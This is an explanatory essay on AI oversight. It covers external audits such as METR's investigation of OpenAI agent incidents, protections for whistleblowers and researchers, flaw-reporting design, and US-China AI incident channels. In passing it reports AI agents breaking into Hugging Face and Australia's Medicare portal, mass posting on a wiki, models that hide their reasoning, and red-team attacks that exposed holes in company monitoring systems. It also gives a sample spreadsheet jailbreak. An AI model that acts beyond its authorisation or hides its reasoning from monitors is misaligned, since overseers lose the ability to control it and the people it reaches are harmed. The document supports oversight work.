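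Any evaluator could add such a sentence, and readers should notice when it is missing. It means that no important cut went unmentioned, but not that the cuts were justified, and it covers only conclusions on the seven questions.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the authors changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they knew a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their findings. The admission is honest, but readers can't know how the report would have read without this concern.

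Some critics went further, saying that the team was far too small, that the questions were far too narrow, and that no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could redact it. In their view, OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. OpenAI could also have withdrawn the invitation at any time, and it could choose not to issue one after the next incident.

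The main defence is that there would otherwise probably have been no outside report, since nothing obliged OpenAI to give anyone access. The company handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still going on. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents."

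The investigation is a good precedent for access to records and openness about terms, but a poor one for scope, because the company decided what the outsiders could examine, and what it left out includes its own conduct. By the standards in the table above, the investigation had some AAL-2 features, such as the interviews and the check for missing records, but its length and breadth were closer to AAL-1.

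### From invitations to rules

Developers have most of the leverage as long as they can choose whether to give evaluators and auditors access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power". He wants a law that requires them to give access and specifies how extensive the evaluations must be. NPR reported at the end of September that no such law existed.

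On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The companies commit to four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside check, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Under the third layer, each company works "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls operate as intended (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

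The accord has some value, because a company that signed it and then refused all outside audits would have to explain why. But the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories name no common auditor, set no testing method, and plan to meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but a company could keep to its wording with a two-week audit by a firm that also sells its products. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

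Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act in Congress on 23 July. The bill would require independent audits, model cards, risk management plans and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

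Under the bill, an outside organisation would have to decide whether a company's precautions reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this model and campaigns for it, explains that the government would license competing organisations to make these assessments and could revoke a licence if an organisation's work proved inadequate in practice. The bill doesn't prescribe a single testing method, which makes sense because methods go out of date quickly.

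If developers can choose among competing verifiers, though, the most lenient one may get the most business. Letting companies pick their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, according to Brundage and colleagues. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but if the government acts only after a verifier's work has failed, the harm may already have happened. Fathom itself wants the bill to give officials more ways to make companies close gaps early. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the board Congress created for accountants after the Enron scandal. It could inspect a sample of audits before anything went wrong.

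OpenAI supports mandatory audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support shouldn't be turned down just because a large developer may prefer one national audit to several state audits, or because its smaller rivals may find the cost harder to bear.

As of early December, Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

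California's SB 53 is in force, but it only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. A company that used none could comply by saying so. These disclosures are still useful because anyone can compare them across companies.

If Congress passes the FRONTIER Act without the "floor" that Trahan announced in November, a stricter state audit rule may not survive.

### How a weak audit shows itself

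A *shallow* audit is one in which the auditor saw too little. A careful reader can often spot it from a single report, by looking for a few things:

- The report doesn't list exclusions, or the exclusions cover exactly what people were worried about.
- The auditor had days rather than weeks, or tested a different version from the one on sale.
- Important facts come only from the company. METR helps readers here by writing "OpenAI stated" wherever it couldn't check something.
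- There is no statement about redactions.
- The conclusion has no expiry date, although the company changes its models every few months.
- The company advertises a narrow finding as a broad one. "The auditor found no serious hacking ability in three weeks" becomes "independently verified as safe".

The last sign counts against the company more than the auditor, but a good auditor will object in public.

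Capture is harder to see, because a captured auditor can write an excellent report about a safe model. Readers have to look at the auditor's record. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest auditor would find something serious in 30% of its audits and a captured one would never report anything serious. The honest auditor would produce ten clean reports in a row less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), so a reader who started with a 25% suspicion of capture should be about 92% sure of it after ten clean reports. An auditor with unusually careful clients would look worse than it deserves, but people should still be suspicious of one that never finds anything.

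It also helps to see what happens after a critical report. If the company changes auditors or cuts back on access, other auditors will learn to soften their criticism. METR's experience looks fairly good so far. In March it reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents, and by October Anthropic had given it more access than before. Also in October, METR published the results of a three-week attack on OpenAI's monitoring system by one of its employees and one of Redwood's, which also found several new vulnerabilities. Neither company seems to have punished METR. But the public record can't show how many criticisms METR softened before publication to avoid being punished.

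## Protecting researchers and employees who report problems

Auditors usually examine a company at its invitation, after it has agreed to their questions and dates. A company that wants to hide a problem will try to keep auditors away from it. The company has much less control over an outside researcher who tests the model without asking, or an employee who witnessed the problem. The researchers who found thousands of posts by OpenAI's agents on an old German wiki needed only the wiki's public edit history.

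Researchers and employees who can safely report problems can make a company's record more believable even if they never report anything. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem that 50 employees know about. If each employee has a 5% chance of disclosing it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. When nothing comes out, the reader can lower that estimate to under 1%. If fear cuts each employee's chance of disclosing the problem to 0.5%, silence lowers the estimate only to 8%. These numbers are invented, and real employees influence each other, but an honest company clearly benefits when its staff feel free to disclose problems.

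### What stops outside researchers

In a 2024 open letter, a group of researchers asked AI companies to protect good-faith research on their models. They wrote in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited the kind of testing that finds flaws. A company could suspend the account of someone who broke the terms, often without a formal way to appeal. Researchers may need the same account for their other work, so the threat of suspension alone could deter them from testing.

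Researchers also faced legal risk. In the United States, companies can use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a section of copyright law that bans breaking digital locks against them. Both have caused trouble for security researchers before. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Strict terms of service mostly discourage people who would have reported what they found, because criminals ignore the terms.

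The letter proposed two voluntary promises. A company offering a *legal safe harbour* wouldn't sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and one offering a *technical safe harbour* wouldn't suspend the researcher's account for it. Researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service.

The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing whether a model will help build a weapon looks a lot like someone who wants the weapon. Under the proposal, independent third parties would help review researchers in advance, or at least when one complains about a suspension. That seems workable for a few hundred known researchers, but probably not for every anonymous user who claims to be one.

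In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta already had legal protections for traditional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. These mostly didn't cover tests of whether a model gives dangerous answers, but OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed stress tests and attacks on its models if researchers disclosed their findings properly, but it made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which makes a promise much less reassuring.

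Companies often revise their policies on researchers who report problems, so a researcher should read the current one before starting. It should cover research into harmful model answers as well as break-ins, promise not to sue, protect the researcher's account, and let someone outside the company settle disputes about whether the researcher acted in good faith. A policy binds only the company that wrote it, so a researcher whose test touches another firm's servers needs that firm's permission too.

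### One flaw, from discovery to publication

Researchers who are safe from lawsuits still need somewhere to send what they find. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel describe a reporting design that 34 experts in AI, law, security and policy published in 2025. They say many researchers reported nothing, and others told only one developer about a flaw that affected several.

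Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot will write a convincing fake email from a bank if the user asks for it as one cell of a spreadsheet. Under the design, the researcher fills in a standard report with the system's name, the times of the tests, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the company policies the answer breaks, and tags showing how urgent the problem is.

The researcher should also report how often the flaw appears. If the spreadsheet trick works in 37 of 200 attempts, the true rate is probably between 13% and 24%. The researcher should try the plain request 200 times as well. If that works just as often, the spreadsheet makes no difference, and the developer would waste time fixing the wrong thing.

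The developer would have a proper reporting page where the researcher could stay anonymous and still answer questions while the company reproduces and fixes the flaw. Many companies offered only an email address. The Medicare case shows what can happen to an important message in a general mailbox, even when the sender is OpenAI.

The report would also go to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would forward it to others whose systems might have the flaw or who could help repair it, such as developers of similar models, firms that build apps on the first model, and sites that host models for download. Government agencies could receive it too. Each developer could then run the same 200 requests on its own model. Forwarding the report is the most valuable part of the design, because a researcher can't be expected to know which products use which model, and companies often don't disclose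 this.

The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the Center would set for sensitive cases. A developer that needed more time would ask the Center for an extension, so a graduate student wouldn't have to negotiate with the lawyers of five companies. If four developers had fixed the flaw and the fifth had not finished, a sensible Center would probably publish a general warning and hold back the exact wording.

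Sending a report to more people makes a leak more likely. With 20 recipients and a 2% chance that each leaks it, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. The Center could reduce this risk by sending the full recipe only to developers who can test it, and telling the others which update to install. The Center would also hold a collection of unrepaired flaws, which would attract thieves, so it would need funding for security at least as good as that of the companies it serves.

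### What California protects employees for

Outside researchers can only test what a company releases. Employees know about unreleased models, ignored warnings and tests left out of the system card, but they can lose their jobs for talking about them.

In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details. Readers couldn't know whether the employees had little to tell or the agreements were preventing them from saying more.

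SB 53 now prohibits contracts and policies that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities, and it bans retaliation against those who do. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how this fits with California's older whistleblower law, which covers all employees who report lawbreaking. Together they work roughly like this:

| What the person reports | Any employee | "Covered" employee | Contractor or outside evaluator |
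| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A breach of the law, including SB 53 | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Either of these, to the press or the public | No explicit protection | No explicit protection | Not protected |

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That might mean a few people on a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, who do much of the testing at frontier companies, but the legislature removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis. The institute thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might still persuade a court that they are an employee.

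Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their boss, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real or that the company has broken the law, but they don't have to be right. The list of recipients doesn't include evaluators such as METR.

The hardest part of reporting a catastrophic risk is meeting the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Most engineers couldn't estimate the number of casualties. Reporting a breach is often easier. For example, any employee who reasonably believes that a large developer is ignoring its own safety framework can report that without showing that anyone might die.

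Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The person who files a report gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for any report that accuses them. But nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to work out who wrote a report, which may not take long on a team of eight.

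An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. According to the law's text on FindLaw, the employee must first show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can also block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten other employees. The state's fine of up to $10,000 matters much less, since it is at most 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

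European law is broader in some respects. The institute notes that the EU's whistleblower directive, unlike SB 53, extends to family members, who in the San Francisco area often work in AI too. The directive also covers contractors, and it sometimes protects people who go public, such as when the danger is imminent. But it focuses on breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, so a safety researcher worried about something that no rule forbids may be better off in California.

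The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors across the United States and let them report problems to Congress. It would cover substantial and specific dangers to public safety without the 50-casualty threshold in California's SB 53. That would close the worst gaps in SB 53, though it wouldn't protect someone who talks to a newspaper.

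### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR.

The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation. About a week later, the company fired all three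 in simultaneous meetings.

The two sides disagree about almost everything that matters:

- Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as a hint that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
- Korbak said the company told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job.
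- Wang said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had once given her access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT staff to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.
- OpenAI said that all three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces, says that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

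Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR in that explanation, although Korbak says his communication with METR was the only reason he heard. The company later said that Signal wasn't an approved app but that its use wasn't the only reason. It hasn't publicly given the other reasons. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox as such. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak, and the three deny leaking to the press.

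Much of the evidence fits both explanations. The three were unusually outspoken. Balesni had been pressing colleagues, a senior executive and a board member for an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. A company that wanted to silence critics might have picked them, but so might one that was honestly looking for a leak, since they talked to outsiders more than most. The disappearing messages are also ambiguous. Korbak calls using them a basic security practice, but doing so also erased the record that could have cleared him.

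OpenAI says it strongly agrees with the recommendations in the three fired researchers' letter of 8 October, which asked it to keep working with outside auditors and to keep its models' reasoning readable. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. Its later actions are better evidence. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. By late October it hadn't done so, and it announced that it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood researchers inside the company.

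OpenAI's refusal to explain counts somewhat against it. Companies have decent reasons to keep personnel matters private, but those reasons weaken when the former employees ask for the specifics in writing, as Balesni did. OpenAI could also have let an outside lawyer read the evidence and state whether it supported the dismissals. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent board members a memo calling its security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI alleged a leak, and Aschenbrenner said the document was harmless and that he had checked it first, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*.

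The public record doesn't show who is right about the three. But the damage inside OpenAI doesn't depend much on who is right, because their former colleagues can't tell which rule they broke either. Korbak says some of those colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. He isn't a neutral witness, but it would be surprising if none of them were afraid.

SB 53 might not have helped Balesni and Korbak if they were fired for their contact with METR and Greenblatt, because neither is on the law's list of protected recipients. Korbak believes he was fired for his warnings inside the company. The law could protect those warnings if they went to the right people and met its definitions, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

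### How much should employees be free to say?

Companies have a serious argument for limiting what employees can disclose. If any employee could share anything with anyone in the name of safety, a rival or a foreign spy would only need to find one who was talkative or gullible. A detail that seems harmless to an employee may be dangerous when combined with another. A company also can't investigate a real leak if staff can hold unrecorded conversations with outsiders and call them safety work. These limits serve AI security as well as profit, because they help protect model weights and research.

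The risk to trade secrets and security is a good argument against open-ended permission to disclose, but a much weaker one against letting employees report to a named recipient. An attorney general, for example, doesn't compete with AI companies. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and the California Legislature told officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. Someone could still leak a report from a government office, but the company already takes that risk when it files its own reports.

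Restricting what employees may share can work for conversations with evaluators. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including the design of its models, which it considers especially likely to leak. Sharing by default, with a short list of exceptions, is a good rule because employees don't have to ask permission for everything they say. Balesni, Korbak and Wang asked OpenAI for something similar, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

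The design of a model can be the safety problem. Balesni worried about designs that let a model reason without writing much down, and a rule that made everything about design confidential would stop employees from telling evaluators about them. A better rule would protect the method and let employees describe its effect. For example, an employee could say, "The new model writes down about half as much of its reasoning." An evaluator would then know what to test, but a competitor would get little help in copying the method. If the evaluator needs the method too, a few named people could read it on the company's premises.

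The rules should also specify which app to use, whom to ask when unsure and how soon that person must answer. A first honest mistake should lead to a warning. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, and written rules would let its staff hold it to that.

### Signs that a channel is failing

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the employee reports it has reviewed, with names removed. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing was wrong, that employees had solved their problems internally, or that they were too scared to report them. It would be reassuring only if employees would have reported problems had there been any.

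A company can help outsiders interpret its silence about problems by publishing how many internal reports it received, how many were anonymous, how long it took to answer, and how many led to a change. If nearly all the reports are anonymous, staff don't trust the company with their names. The board could also occasionally file a harmless test report to check whether anyone replies and whether anyone tries to identify the sender.

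It is a bad sign when serious problems reach the press first, because people who trust an internal channel will usually try it before risking their careers by talking to a journalist. One leak proves little, since people also leak out of vanity or to hurt a rival. But if a newspaper reports a danger and the internal channel has no record of it, the board should ask why. If the channel does have a record and nobody acted on it for months, that inaction probably explains the leak.

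Signs that outside researchers are poorly protected include unanswered appeals against account suspensions, and flaws that one developer fixed long ago but that still affect other developers' models. Flaw reports may also drop suddenly after a company threatens a researcher with a lawsuit, and the company may be tempted to present that drop as proof that its models have become safer.

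## Sharing information between rival states

Employees and outside researchers can tell a government what a company on its own territory is hiding, but they are much less useful for learning what a foreign rival is hiding. An engineer in Shenzhen who wrote to Washington about a secret training run would risk a spying charge, and so would an American who wrote to Beijing. Rival states therefore mostly have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whatever they agree to show each other.

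### The window for an agreement

Arms control negotiators have struggled with sharing information between rival states for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rivals seldom agree to arm less, although they would all save money, because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn things that would help in an attack. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like, which costs very little compared with an arms race.

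In the model, one state could secretly build a weapon, at some cost and with some chance of success. A second state offers concessions if the first does not build one, and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors. Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they may also give the second state an advantage in a war or an arms race. The agreement lasts only if neither state would do better by breaking it.

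Monitoring therefore has a minimum and a maximum. Under the *transparency requirement*, it must be good enough that a state gains nothing by cheating. Under the *security requirement*, it mustn't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than keep the deal. The tension between these requirements is the *transparency–security trade-off*. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of monitoring meets both requirements, even though both states would be better off with an agreement.

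Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

chance of punishment × value of the deal ≥ chance that arming succeeds × gain from success − cost of arming

Suppose a secret programme costs 5, has a 10% chance of success, and would be worth 300 if it succeeded. Its expected net gain is then 25. If the deal is worth 50 to the state, the chance of punishment has to be at least 50% to deter it. In the model, a finished weapon is always discovered, which accounts for 10 of those 50 percentage points. To make up the other 40, monitoring has to catch about 44% of the attempts that haven't succeeded yet.

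Now suppose the deal is worth 100 to the inspecting state. Attacking is worth 40 if that state knows nothing about the other's defences, and more as its inspectors see more:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Does cheating pay? | Value of attacking if inspectors see few other secrets | Value of attacking if they see many |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Yes | 56 | 72 |
| 40% | Yes | 72 | 104 |
| 50% | No | 80 | 120 |
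| 70% | No | 96 | 152 |
| 90% | No | 112 | 184 |

The two states can agree on any level of transparency between about 44% and 75% if inspectors see few other secrets. If inspectors see many, attacking becomes worth more than the deal at about 38%, before monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, so no level works.

When spies and satellites can provide the minimum transparency a deal needs, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which involves no inspectors. In their model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was cheating, however tempting cheating was. So negotiators who can't make two governments trust each other may still make progress by designing a narrower inspection.

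### Evidence from arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. France wanted inspections before it would limit either. Britain refused, partly to hide what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", its dangerously low stocks of war material.

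The second case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to get him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to worry that inspections would expose how he was protected. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Another common explanation for the obstruction is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman, who rely here on research by Gregory Koblentz, reject it for lack of evidence.

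During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly agreed to limit weapons they could count from a distance. Talks on a freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once both sides had good satellites. Medium-range missiles were harder to count because mobile launchers moved them, often at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its factories. The 1987 treaty banning these missiles relied on a narrower method. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal.

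The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, so a problem that came up in all of them is probably common. How often the problem decided the outcome is less clear, because a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always claim that inspections would be dangerous, and may leave many memos to that effect in its archives.

### What an AI inspection would reveal

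The trade-off between transparency and security gets worse when the technology being limited is small, quick to make or easily mistaken for a civilian product, and when other secrets are kept in the same building. Coe and Vaynman give cyber weapons as an example of something harder to limit than warships. For AI, the trade-off depends on what the inspector wants to know. The ratings below are judgements.

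| Subject | Could a rival find out without inspectors? | What else an inspection might reveal | Trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing capacity | Largely, since big data centres are hard to hide and use a lot of power | Suppliers, site security, how to cut the power | Fairly mild |
| Model weights | Only if the developer publishes them or a spy steals them | The model itself | Severe |
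| Training methods | Partly, from papers and former staff | Ideas that the rival can use at once | Severe |
| Military use | Rarely | Plans, targets and weaknesses | Severe |

Computing capacity is the part of AI that rival states can most easily count, as they once counted battleships. An agreement on the number of advanced chips at large sites might need only light inspection. But the same chips can run a shopping assistant one day and train a hacking model the next, so a limit on how they are used would need much closer monitoring.

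Model weights are in one way harder to open to inspection than missiles, because an inspector who copies the weights leaves with the model. American agencies have already accused six Chinese companies of training their systems on the output of American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China calls the accusation "groundless". The United States seems very unlikely to let a Chinese inspector near the weights themselves.

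The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman note that a few would make little difference, but that a high rate makes deals harder to sustain because an honest state may be punished anyway. False alarms could be common with AI, since a prohibited training run and an ordinary commercial one may look the same from outside.

### Could sharing make a race worse?

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman argued in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) that competitors who know each other's capabilities may take more risks, even if nobody steals or attacks anything.

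In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system then works safely with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise, a disaster harms everyone.

Suppose two teams are in a race, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If capabilities are public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. On a scale where complete safety would use up a lead of 1, a team with a lead of 0.4 can be 40% safe. If it were more careful, the other team could cut its own safety and overtake it. With a lead of 0.05, the chance of disaster is 95%. If neither team knows its position in the race, cutting safety is less certain to bring victory, and both teams are more careful on average.

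This result depends on some strong assumptions:

- The smallest lead wins everything.
- Care always costs speed.
- Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't raise its capability.
- The teams can't make a binding agreement to be careful.

A later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager loosens the first assumption, so that a lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. Sharing information then leads teams to cut corners if they discover they are close together, but lets them relax if they discover they are far apart. In the model, the second effect is usually larger, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead counts for more.

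In this example, two teams each have a capability between 0 and 0.5. In the second row, every 0.1 of lead adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning.

| | Chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities | If both know everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any lead wins outright | 75% | 83% |
| A lead improves the odds | 50% | 49% |

The gain in the second row is tiny, so it is hardly a reason to publish everything. But it shows that the warning depends a lot on how decisive a small lead is, and nobody really knows how decisive one would be in AI. The two governments' beliefs about this matter more here than the truth. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to think it can catch up, according to VOA. If both sides also believe that the first to reach some level of AI wins permanently,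 a gap like this is about the worst one to draw attention to.

### What to share first

Incidents are a good place for rival states to start sharing information, because the recipient can use the information to protect itself and the sender can usually leave out how its model works. Reporting an incident does reveal something about the model's capabilities, for example that it can break into a bank, but the bank's government may well find that out anyway.

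States can also share safety methods, such as how to seal off a test, watch a large group of agents, or decide when to stop them. If a rival copies these, its accidents become less likely to reach the country that shared the methods. States should not share some other methods, such as realistic hacking tests. Sharing a technique that makes a model more obedient is also risky, because the technique may make the model a better weapon.

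Rival states should share details of their AI capabilities last, especially scores for unreleased models and plans for new computing capacity. The US government has classified some of its tests of models' hacking skill, so it is very unlikely to share the results with China. One exception is a capability that criminals are about to get. If a company is going to publish the weights of a model that could be used to shut down hospitals, both governments would benefit from an early warning about what to repair.

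### The channel agreed in September

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). That was sensible, because a dispute over chips could have delayed the alerts for years.

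Five days later, after the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. China's foreign ministry described the agreement in nearly the same terms. But the White House said the leaders had settled on the term "super intelligence" for the technology, while the Chinese statement used "AI", according to The Straits Times. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

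Neither government has publicly defined what should trigger an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that what a notification would contain was also unclear at the time. Experts who spoke to VOA had different events in mind. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggested that an alert might follow when an AI agent gets into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would fit Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

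Two thresholds for reporting incidents would work better than one. Technical staff could exchange messages about any unauthorised entry and refer only cases of serious harm to more senior officials. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, a number an office could handle but a president could not. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson pointed out that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

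EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A new channel won't help if nobody answers it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

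Bessent and He lead the AI dialogue as part of US-China trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This gives the dialogue senior backing but also ties it to tariffs. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, officials may also stop taking calls about AI. The alerts should go through a permanent office with staff on duty at night, so that they don't depend on two politicians or on trade relations.

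The third gap is that governments can't warn each other about an incident until the company involved tells its own government. Triolo said both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal law, and California's would not cover many break-ins abroad. Even if the channel between governments worked, a warning could therefore be delayed while a company's lawyers decided whether to report the incident.

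### What the November round produced

Bessent raised expectations on 10 November. The United States and China expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cited the Xinhua news agency. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would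 apply.

Bessent was more specific about military use, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement is useful because cautious officers in both countries can cite it, but compliance would be extremely hard to check. An inspector would have to watch military commanders make decisions, which is among the most sensitive things a state does. The wording would also technically allow a person to approve whatever the computer suggests.

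The November round produced one principle and a promise of more. The public accounts give no trigger, contact or opening date for the channel, and don't make clear whether the exchange on testing took place. McGuire had said the modest September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A one-page list of duty officers would be a better result from that meeting than another statement about guardrails.

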